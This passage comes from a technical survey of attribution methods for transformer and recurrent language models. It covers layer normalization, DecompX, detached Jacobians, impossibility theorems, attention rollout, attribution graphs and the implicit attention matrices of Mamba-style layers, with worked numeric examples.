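| Lengths with residual connection and first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Lengths with residual connection and both layer normalizations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding the first layer normalization ruined the ranking, and adding the second restored it. The likely cause is the learned factors in $\gamma$, which are extreme for a few coordinates in each layer normalization. *GlobEnc* found strongly negative correlations between the extreme factors of the two normalizations. If the first multiplies a coordinate by 10 and the second multiplies it by 0.1, the effects cancel by the end of the layer, but an analyst who measures lengths between the two steps mostly measures that coordinate. *GlobEnc* offers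 the cancellation only as speculation, though the correlations support it.

The measure with one layer normalization exactly reconstructs the attention block's output. The measure with two isn't exact for the layer, because it skips the feed-forward block, yet it correlated far better with the benchmark (0.73 against −0.21). The benchmark is itself an attribution method, so a high correlation doesn't prove faithfulness, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. It also casts some doubt on the 18.8% in the previous table, because Kobayashi and colleagues measured lengths at the same point, between the two normalizations. Their 22.3% avoids this problem because they measured it before layer normalization.

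### Through the feed-forward block

A feed-forward block multiplies a vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only the activation function is difficult to split among tokens. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a straight line through the origin. If the tokens' parts of a coordinate add up to $a$ and the activation function turns $a$ into $f(a)$, the method multiplies each part by the slope $f(a)/a$. The products add up to $f(a)$, so the reconstruction stays exact.

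Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, use a local linear approximation instead, the tangent to the curve at $a$. The tangent usually misses the origin, so it leaves a constant, which they put in a separate "bias-like" term. This is exact as well, but it can give the opposite answer. GELU, the activation function in BERT, turns an input of −1 into −0.159. If token A supplies 1 of that input and token B supplies −2, the two rules give:

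| Rule | Token A | Token B | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | 0.159 | −0.317 | 0 |
| Tangent | −0.083 | 0.167 | −0.242 |

Both rows add up to −0.159, apart from rounding, but a different token raises the output in each. The signs differ because GELU dips slightly before rising, so its tangent can slope downward. Modarressi and colleagues disregard the dip because the values there are small. For an input of 1, both slopes would be positive and the tokens would keep their order.

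*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) uses Integrated Gradients. For one coordinate and a path that starts at zero, the average slope is again $f(a)/a$, so the result matches the line through the origin. The paper also illustrates that the feed-forward block matters because the token with the longest vector before the block may not have the longest one after it.

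Bias vectors pose another problem, because the model adds them regardless of the input and they belong to no token. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the bias in layer normalization. Oh and Schuler keep biases separate. Modarressi and colleagues divide each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and each token's vector. Suppose token A contributes 1, token B contributes −3, and the bias is 12:

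| Rule | Token A | Token B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bias separate | 1 | −3 | 12 |
| Split it equally | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Divide it by absolute dot product | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 10. Under the last rule, B overtakes A because B's value was negative and further from zero than A's. In tests by Modarressi and colleagues, including biases changed the ranking of tokens only slightly. They still recommend including biases, because this shows which tokens count for and against a prediction. But the example suggests caution about that use, since whether B counts for or against the output depends on the rule.

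DecompX carries each token's vectors through all the layers and then through the final classifier. The result is one signed number per token for each class, and the numbers add up to the class's logit. Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens at several rates and recorded the average drop in the probability of the predicted class:

| Method | Sentiment | Sentence implication | Question answering | Hate speech |
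|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths with both layer normalizations | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| The same, with the feed-forward block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Keeping only the top 10% of tokens in the sentiment task lowered accuracy by 2.64 points when DecompX ranked the tokens, 7.34 with the next-best vector-based method and 15.6 with the best gradient-based one.

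These gains are large, but they probably come partly from DecompX's use of signed scores. The other methods in the table give no negative scores, since Modarressi and colleagues reduced gradients to lengths. A token that strongly opposes the predicted class can therefore rank near the top under those methods, and masking it raises that class's probability. Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks or the biases. But without the classifier, DecompX also uses lengths, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of including the classifier from the benefit of having signs.

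Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, give a different reason to prefer methods that cover the whole model. They trained a sentiment classifier so that its last-layer attention weights would match the words people had marked as reasons for the label. On a scale where 50 is chance, the match rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The match between DecompX scores and the same words barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. The classifier probably learned to produce the desired last-layer weights while relying on much the same words as before.

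Forcing attention combined across all layers to match instead raised the DecompX score to 76.9 but made the classifier less accurate. This suggests that the second kind of training did change what the model relied on. The experiment shows that a superficial change did not distort DecompX's results, but it doesn't prove that DecompX divides credit correctly.

### A language model as one linear map

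The same approach works for current language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied it to six model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and to models with up to 70 billion parameters. He used the software that normally computes gradients but told it to treat three things as constants: the scale in layer normalization, the attention weights, and the curved part of each activation function. What remains is linear. The result, which he calls the detached Jacobian, is one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and the model's final vector is

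$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for token i at the model's input. Many of these models have no bias vectors, so there is no leftover constant to divide.

The standard deviation of the reconstruction error, relative to that of the output, was about one part in a thousand with 16-bit numbers and one in a million with 32-bit numbers. In a later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, it was below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit numbers. Because the error shrinks as numerical precision increases, it is almost certainly due to rounding.

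Each matrix is valid only for the input that produced it. It also differs from the ordinary Jacobian, which contains the rates at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. For example, $x^2$ equals 9 at $x = 3$. Writing it as $x \cdot x$ and freezing one factor at 3 gives the linear map $3x$, which also returns 9 at that input. But the slope of this map is 3, while the true rate of change of $x^2$ at that point is 6. Multiplying the input by the true rate gives 18, which is the wrong output. Golden likewise found that the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output of language models.

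*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary Jacobian to score tokens by how much a small change in each could move the prediction. Two of its three scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The scores aren't meant to divide up the output, so they don't have to add up to it.

Golden also computed a matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B and mixed its effect into the model's processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix evidently contains something the model can use in another prompt, but this was one of three pilot examples, and it doesn't test whether individual token scores are correct.

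### From exact to faithful

A tiny reconstruction error shows that the algebra is correct, but it is little evidence that the credit is divided correctly. A table that assigned the whole output to the first token and nothing to the others would have no error. A reconstruction is more informative than such a table because it follows the model's own operations, though its faithfulness depends on what it holds fixed.

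A reconstruction that freezes the attention weights doesn't explain why the weights have those values. For example, in the text "Anna ordered tea and Ben ordered coffee. Ben ordered", a head at the last position might use the second "Ben" to find "coffee" and copy it. The reconstruction would attribute the head's output to "coffee" and almost none of it to the second "Ben", even though changing that word to "Anna" would change the answer to "tea". In the gradient formula that Lopardo and colleagues derived, a token has an effect through its value vector and another through the attention weights, and the reconstruction keeps only the first. It is therefore suitable for finding where the content of the answer came from, but not for explaining why the model chose "coffee" over "tea".

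Freezing an activation function's slope can hide the effect of a token that blocks another. If one token contributes 3 to a ReLU's input and another contributes −4, the total is −1, so the output and the slope are both 0. Neither token gets any credit, even though the second lowered the output from 3 to 0.

One could try to fix this by letting everything vary, but products have no unique split. Suppose a number p goes from 1 to 3 while v goes from 2 to 4. Their product goes from 2 to 12, a change of 10:

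| Order of the changes | Credit for p | Credit for v |
|---|---|---|
| v changes first | 8 | 2 |
| p changes first | 4 | 6 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 4 |

With the other factor held at its old value, the change in p contributes 4 and the change in v contributes 2. The remaining 4 arises only because both changed. Splitting it equally between them is a reasonable convention, but the model doesn't require it. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention for attention weights and values.

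The same choice arises inside Golden's reconstruction. In Llama models, the feed-forward block multiplies two quantities computed from the same vector, one of which first passes through an activation function and acts as a gate. Golden freezes the gate and lets the other factor vary. Freezing the other factor and the nonlinear part of the gate instead would have given an equally exact sum. If token A alone determined the gate and token B alone determined the other factor, Golden's version would give all the credit to B, and the alternative would give it all to A.

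Even when the vectors are agreed on, turning them into numbers again requires a choice between length, direction and distance. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, tested whether such numbers mean anything in practice. They trained models to translate into English from Russian and from progressively larger groups of languages, including three Russian models that differed only in their random starting points. They split each output vector exactly into a few parts, such as those from the source sentence and from the translation so far, and measured each part's relative length and its cosine with the whole. These numbers tracked a model's quality over the whole test set well but were less informative about single sentences. The three Russian models also sometimes differed from one another more than models trained on different groups of languages did.

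Mickus and Vázquez conclude that the geometry reflects the particular model more than the particular sentence. This is a good reason not to generalize from one model's reconstruction to another's. The splits could still be faithful, since two training runs may produce models that work differently.

### What a fixed total rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that requiring scores to add up can make them useless for some purposes. It considers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. A linear method scores each feature on its own whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations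 of the other features.

A model with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 1. With only one feature, completeness forces its score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0:

| Model | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output equals the input | 1 | 1 |
| Output rises to 2 at an input of 0.5, then falls to 1 at an input of 1 and keeps falling | 1 | −2 |
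| Output equals the input near 1 but is 5 at an input of 0 | −4 | 1 |

The first two models have the same score, but raising the input increases one model's output and decreases the other's. The first and third behave identically near 1 but have scores with opposite signs.

The theorem generalizes this. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling, a rich enough class of models contains one of each kind with exactly the same score for that feature. The proof fixes the model's behavior near the actual input and adjusts it further away, where the baseline lies, until the score reaches the desired value. Neural networks can easily represent the simple functions this requires. Anyone who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of telling the two cases apart better than by guessing. The guaranteed rates of correct answers in the two cases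 add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

By contrast, the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, because it doesn't depend on the baseline. It has well-known weaknesses for larger changes.

Guarantees over all possible models are hard to achieve, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In a very simple family of curves, any complete and linear method gives a score whose sign disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Gradients and two related methods sometimes did better on tables, but no method did well on images. The experiments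 didn't include language models, where users usually want to know the effect of replacing a whole word rather than slightly changing a number.

The theorem shows that satisfying its two requirements doesn't tell a user how the model would respond to a change. Sarpong and Commey misleadingly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

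The theorem doesn't apply directly to DecompX or to Golden's matrices, which depend on how a network is built and sum to the output rather than to a difference from a baseline. But the basic problem remains, because when the input is a single token and the model has no biases, the token's score must equal the output, no matter how the output would respond to a different token.

Later impossibility results concern features that carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. Scoring groups would also help with products. In the earlier example, p would get 4, v would get 2, and the pair would get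 the remaining 4, which would not have to be split between p and v.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to find out whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, one can change the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes.

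## Combining attributions across layers and generated tokens

Most of the matrices discussed so far describe a single layer. A prediction depends on all the layers and, in a long answer, on tokens the model generated earlier. Researchers therefore chain attribution matrices, and a rescaling that makes little difference in one matrix can determine how the inputs rank when several are chained.

### Attention rollout

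Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which Sarpong and Commey still list as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. It averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer. It then adds the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, divides by two so that each row sums to one again, and multiplies the layers together:

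$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer $\ell$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $R$ is the result. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a final position and adds up the results.

Take a model with two tokens and two identical layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0). The second token's attention weights are (0.9, 0.1). With half the weight on the residual connection, the second row becomes (0.45, 0.55). Information from token 1 can move to the second position in the second layer, which contributes 0.45, or move in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.25. Token 1's total attribution at the second position is therefore 0.70. If the residual connection gets 0.8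 of the weight instead, the second row is (0.18, 0.82) and the total falls to 0.33.

| Weight on the residual connection | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Changing the residual weight changes which token ranks highest, and adding layers changes it back. With enough layers, token 1 ranks highest because left-to-right attention lets weight move to it but never away from it. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction. They warned that rollout would favor early tokens in models that have it, and that users should first correct for how many tokens each position can attend to.

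The one-half comes from the arithmetic, since two rows that each sum to one add up to two. It amounts to assuming that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. In BERT, however, Kobayashi and colleagues measured that about four fifths of a position's vector was already there before the attention step, so 0.8 is closer to the truth. *GlobEnc* compared rollout with a fixed half and with the share measured at each position. The scores are correlations with a gradient-based ranking:

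| What rollout multiplies | Sentiment | Sentence implication | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths of weighted vectors, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths of weighted vectors, measured share | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Measuring the residual connection's contribution helped in every case. With attention weights on the sentiment task, giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half did even worse than leaving it out, which gave −0.11.

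Abnar and Zuidema's own tests were more favorable to rollout. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each word with a placeholder and recorded the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, attention weights correlated with these effects at 0.29 and rollout at 0.71. But first-layer attention weights alone reached 0.69, so multiplying all six layers added almost nothing to the result from the first, where each vector still represents its own word. On a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for attention weights.

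They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each token. In the two-layer example with a fixed half, token 1 gets 0.90 and token 2 gets 0.55. The scores can add up to more than one because the method computes each token's flow separately. In the verb model, flow matched the gradients better than rollout did, 0.61 to 0.54, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

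Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and layer normalization, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix transmits, not for how the model's vectors change. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) adds that summing over all paths collects many weak signals in deep models, so the map can be too diffuse to single out the important tokens.

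Indirect paths may still be informative, though. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) studied a model that estimates a person's pulse from video and keeps only the strongest connections in each layer. About 48% of the attribution that rollout assigned between different positions went to pairs the model had masked, because one position can reach another through a third. This leakage, as the paper calls it, made the maps focus less on skin, the region a person would expect the model to use, but rollout did about as well as ordinary attention weights on a faithfulness test.

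### Multiplying signed scores

Rollout works smoothly because its entries are never negative. If every row of two such matrices sums to one, then so does every row of their product, and no entry can exceed one. Contribution weights also sum to one, so they may look equally suitable, but they can be negative. Suppose that the second token's row is (−2, 3) in both layers and the first token's row is still (1, 0):

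| Treatment of the second row | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | −2, 3 | −8, 9 |
| Clip negatives, then set the total to one | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Take absolute values, then set the total to one | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.64, 0.36 |

Keeping the signs leaves the row sum at one, but the row's second entry triples with every layer and would reach 59,049 after ten. Clipping negative values to zero removes token 1. Taking absolute values ranks token 1 first after two layers, even though it contributed negatively to the output in both.

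Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. If a token adds 0.5 to an output through one position and subtracts 0.5 through another, its combined score is zero, which is correct as a net effect but hides both paths. Clipping negative values to zero before summing keeps only the positive path and gives a score of 0.5, while summing absolute values gives 1.

A path with two negative steps has a positive product, which makes sense if a token weakens something that would otherwise have weakened the output. Clipping removes this path, and taking absolute values makes it look the same as a path with two supporting steps.

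Many methods incur these losses to keep the products stable. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) removes negative contributions at each step as it combines layers. A later method, GAE, multiplies each attention map by the positive part of its gradient before applying rollout, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes. The gradient makes the result specific to one output, but a connection that lowered that output receives no attribution at any layer.

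### Tracing routes with a threshold

Layers can also be connected without multiplying matrices. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) starts at the final vector and works backward. It scores each input to that vector, keeps the inputs that score above a threshold such as 0.04, and repeats the procedure for each vector it kept. It uses the ALTI score, which measures how close each input is to the sum of the inputs, sets negative values to zero and divides by the total.

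Each score measures a connection's share of the next vector, not of the final prediction. A threshold of 0.04 would keep a chain of three connections that score 0.05 each, although their product is only 0.000125. It would remove a direct connection that scores 0.03, although that connection's share of the final vector is 240 times larger. The resulting graph therefore shows which steps mattered locally, but a long route in it may have had very little effect on the answer.

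The effect of the threshold also depends on how finely the researcher divides the layer. Ferrando and Voita split attention into one piece for each head and token but leave the feed-forward block whole, which they note is one reason feed-forward blocks usually score higher. A longer text spreads attention over more pieces, so more of them may fall below the same threshold. Ferrando and Voita also drop the small attention pieces and rescale the rest to sum to one before adding up heads, but saw no significant difference from doing so.

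In GPT-2, the routes largely contained the attention heads that earlier researchers had found by activation patching, which replaces part of a model's computation with the corresponding part from another prompt. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes also included several heads that were active for almost any prompt. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

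The choice of comparison prompt can change the conclusion as much as the choice of normalization can. In a second task, the model had to give a year later than the one in the prompt. Earlier work had used years ending in "01" for comparison, but the model still has to find a number larger than 01, and the same heads stayed important. When the comparison years ended in "00", the heads for comparing numbers became less important. Ferrando and Voita use this result to argue that patching is fragile, but their own subtraction also depends on the choice of comparison prompt.

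In their main removal tests, Cunningham and Cirone removed the same percentage of tokens from every layer. When they instead ranked the scores from all layers together and applied a single threshold, the results became less stable, especially in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, which have several attention sinks. They point to previous evidence that later layers often matter less than earlier ones.

Normalizing contribution weights to sum to one in each layer hides the size of each layer's output. Suppose one layer's attention output has length 10 and another's has length 1. A token with a contribution weight of 0.1 in the first layer adds 1 along the output's direction, while a token with a weight of 0.3 in the second adds only 0.3. Ranking by weight across all layers still places the second token above the first. Ranking tokens within each layer avoids this problem, but it removes the same number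 of tokens from every layer, regardless of how much the layer matters.

Ferrando and Voita's single threshold is easier to defend on this point because their total includes the residual connection. When attention adds little compared with what the residual connection carries, each piece of its output gets a small share of the total.

### Following influence through a generated answer

A model that reasons in writing may write down a fact from the prompt in its first sentence and use that sentence later. Attributing the final answer directly to the prompt can miss that fact. Walker and Ewetz address this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* with a method called CAGE. CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated token depended on every earlier token, including generated ones. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides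 each generated token's row of scores by its total.

If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The first term contains direct influence, the second contains influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because each token depends only on earlier ones. Prompt tokens have no incoming influence, so every path ends at a prompt token, and the prompt tokens' scores for each generated token add up to one.

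For example, suppose an answer has a direct score of 0.1 for prompt sentence P, 0.3 for prompt sentence Q and 0.6 for an intermediate sentence. If the intermediate sentence got 0.9 of its score from P and 0.1 from Q, then P's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and Q's is 0.36. Including the intermediate step therefore changes the highest-scoring prompt sentence from Q to P.

Without normalization to a fixed total, the choice of units can determine whether P or Q ranks higher. Multiplying a whole matrix by one positive number doesn't change a ranking based on row sums, but it can reverse this one because the scores of paths with more steps grow faster. Suppose the unnormalized scores are 3 from Q to the answer, 1 from the intermediate sentence to the answer, and 1 from P to the intermediate sentence. Q's total is 3 and P's is 1 × 1 = 1. In units a tenth as large, Q's total becomes 30 and P's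 becomes 10 × 10 = 100.

Setting every total to one also inflates small scores. A comma that would have appeared after almost any prompt may have only tiny scores, but after division it passes on as much influence as a number the model calculated. The problem is limited if later tokens depend little on the comma.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons, although some results were nearly equal, such as 0.184 against 0.185. The average gain was 11% on a question-answering dataset and a fact-listing task, and 16% on math problems.

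Another test added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics problems and checked whether the attribution covered the original ones. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. But a sentence counted as covered only if its share was between half and one and a half times an equal split. This criterion rewards evenly spread attribution, even if the model relied much more on one sentence than on another.

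They also tested the normalization itself, on 100 question-answering inputs. Lower scores are better:

| Base method and model | Direct attribution | CAGE, clipped, rows sum to one | CAGE, clipped only | CAGE, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deletion, Qwen 3 8B | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Sentence deletion, Qwen 3 14B | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

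For sentence deletion, dropping the fixed total lost about half of the gain on the smaller model and all of it on the larger one, which fits Walker and Ewetz's statement that relaxing either constraint consistently made the results worse. The last row is an exception, because clipping without a fixed total did better there by 0.005. That difference is far too small to favor that version, but it suggests that the benefit of fixed totals depends on the base method. Clipping by itself made little difference in any row.

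### Attribution graphs of features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a method paper from Anthropic, uses nearly the same formula for graphs of a model's internal features. A feature is a learned unit that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as the word "digital" or an instruction to say a word beginning with D. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks from a small number of active features. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced software that makes such graphs for popular open models.

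When the transcoder replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of the test cases. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed as separate error nodes, and freeze the attention weights and the scale in layer normalization. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt. A connection's score is the source's activation times a fixed weight, and the signed scores entering a feature add up to its input before the activation function.

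These graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers need a way to decide which to show. They take the absolute value of each score, divide the scores entering each node by their total, and add up all paths to the output as CAGE does. They mention clipping negative scores as a simple alternative, but the two rules can disagree about which nodes matter. Suppose a feature receives 5, −4 and 1, which add up to 2:

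| Rule | Source of 5 | Source of −4 | Source of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Clipping | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |

Taking absolute values keeps the opposing source in the graph, but its influence score doesn't show that it opposed anything, so a reader has to check the signed connections. Clipping would probably remove the source from the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and scored 0.70 on their measure of how much of the computation the graph covers. A 95% threshold left 236 nodes and scored 0.87, and a 70% threshold left 27 nodes and scored 0.58.

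Error nodes have no incoming connections, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from prompt tokens and 39% came from error nodes. Including the errors in the total shows how much is unexplained. If an analyst removed them before normalizing, the other scores would still add up to 100% and the graph would look complete. Error nodes can also hide the mechanism a reader wants to understand. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

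Other omissions don't show up as errors. The graphs include only active features, so if one feature completely silences another, the silenced feature has no node. Like other reconstructions that freeze the attention weights, the graphs also don't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

To check the influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence score, which is good evidence that the scores find features with large effects. The test did not check signs, because the researchers took absolute values of the changes too. They also kept the attention weights frozen during the test.

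They also made the same changes in the original model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A path that crosses many layers is therefore less reliable than a short one, even when every connection along it has a high score.

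## How recurrent models yield attention-like matrices

An attention layer computes a token-to-token matrix as it runs, but a recurrent layer doesn't. The recurrent layer processes text from left to right and keeps a state, a fixed-size block of numbers that it updates at every token. Information from earlier tokens can reach a later position only through this state. An analyst can still construct a matrix by calculating how much of each earlier token remains in the state when the layer reads from it.

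Recurrent layers take few resources to run on long texts because the state never grows. Mamba and RWKV models use them in place of attention, and several large models released in 2026 are hybrids that alternate them with attention layers. According to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, a Chinese news report, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T has 69 recurrent layers and 23 attention layers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 69 and 24. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes five small research models in which 80% of the layers are recurrent. Exact retrieval from a long text is difficult for recurrent layers because many pieces of information share the same finite state, as Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) explain in *Gated DeltaNet-2*. Attention layers can offset this weakness.

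### Unrolling a recurrence

In the simplest case, the state is a single number. At each step, the layer multiplies the old state by a decay $a_t$ and adds the new input:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Suppose the decay is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.8 at step 3. The state starts as $x_1$ and becomes $0.5x_1 + x_2$ at step 2. Step 3 multiplies all of that by 0.8 and adds $x_3$, which gives $0.4x_1 + 0.8x_2 + x_3$. The three results form a matrix:

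| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Output 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.2 |

The layer's implicit attention is a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the decays applied after an input. Summing the inputs weighted by these entries gives the layer's exact output, but treats the decays as constants. In older state-space models such as S4, the decays are constant, so the matrix is the same for every text. Newer layers compute the decays from the tokens, so the matrix leaves out each token's effect on the decays.

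For example, a token that starts a new topic might lower the decay at step 3 from 0.8 to 0.01. The last row becomes 0.005, 0.01 and 1. The third token has removed nearly everything before it, but its own entry is still 1. Dividing the row by its total makes this change visible in the token's own share, which rises from 45% to 99%. But a token that left the decay unchanged and wrote much more strongly than the others would also get a high share.

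### From Mamba to Gated DeltaNet

Real layers have larger states. At each token, they compute a key, which determines where in the state to write, and a query, which determines what to read. (Papers on Mamba call these B and C.) The main types differ in how they forget:

| Layer | Implicit attention matrices | Separate decays | Erases selected content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | One per channel | One per state coordinate | No |
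| Mamba-2 | One per head | One per head | No |
| RWKV-6 | One per head | One per key coordinate | No |
| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | One per head | Yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per head | One per key coordinate | Yes |

A channel is a single coordinate of the token vectors, and Mamba runs a separate recurrence for each one. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled it in the same way as the scalar example. If a channel's state has N coordinates, the weight of token j at position i is

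$$w_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} q_i[m]\left(\prod_{u=j+1}^{i} a_u[m]\right) k_j[m],$$

where $q_i$ is the query at position i and $k_j$ is the key of token j. Each decay is between 0 and 1, so every term in the sum shrinks with distance, but the sum itself can grow. Take a key of (1, 1), a query of (1, −1) and constant decays of 0.9 and 0.5. The token's weight is 0 at its own position, 0.4 one step later and 0.56 after two steps. With a query of (−1, 1), the last two weights are −0.4 and −0.56.

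In Mamba-2, all the coordinates in a head share one decay, so the weight splits into two factors:

$$w_{ij} = \left(\prod_{u=j+1}^{i} a_u\right)(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

*Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this split for a model that combines Mamba layers with attention. The dot product measures how well a token's content matches the query, and the product of decays depends on what came after the token. In some layers, the decays push the weights of early video tokens close to zero regardless of how relevant those tokens are.

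RWKV-6 has a separate decay for each key coordinate, as in the Mamba formula, but uses one matrix per head. It also multiplies the current token's key by a learned factor instead of a decay, so the diagonal of its matrix is computed differently from the other entries.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.8 and Olmicro, can also erase. Its state S is a matrix that stores value vectors under keys, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues give its update as

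$$S_t = a_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

The decay $a_t$ fades everything in the state equally. The factor in parentheses acts only on what the state already holds under the current key. If the key has length one and $\beta_t$ is 1, the layer replaces that content completely, and if $\beta_t$ is 0, it leaves the content alone and writes nothing new. Reading the state with $q_i$ and unrolling gives

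$$w_{ij} = \beta_j\, q_i^\top G_i G_{i-1}\cdots G_{j+1}k_j, \qquad G_u = a_u(I-\beta_u k_u k_u^\top).$$

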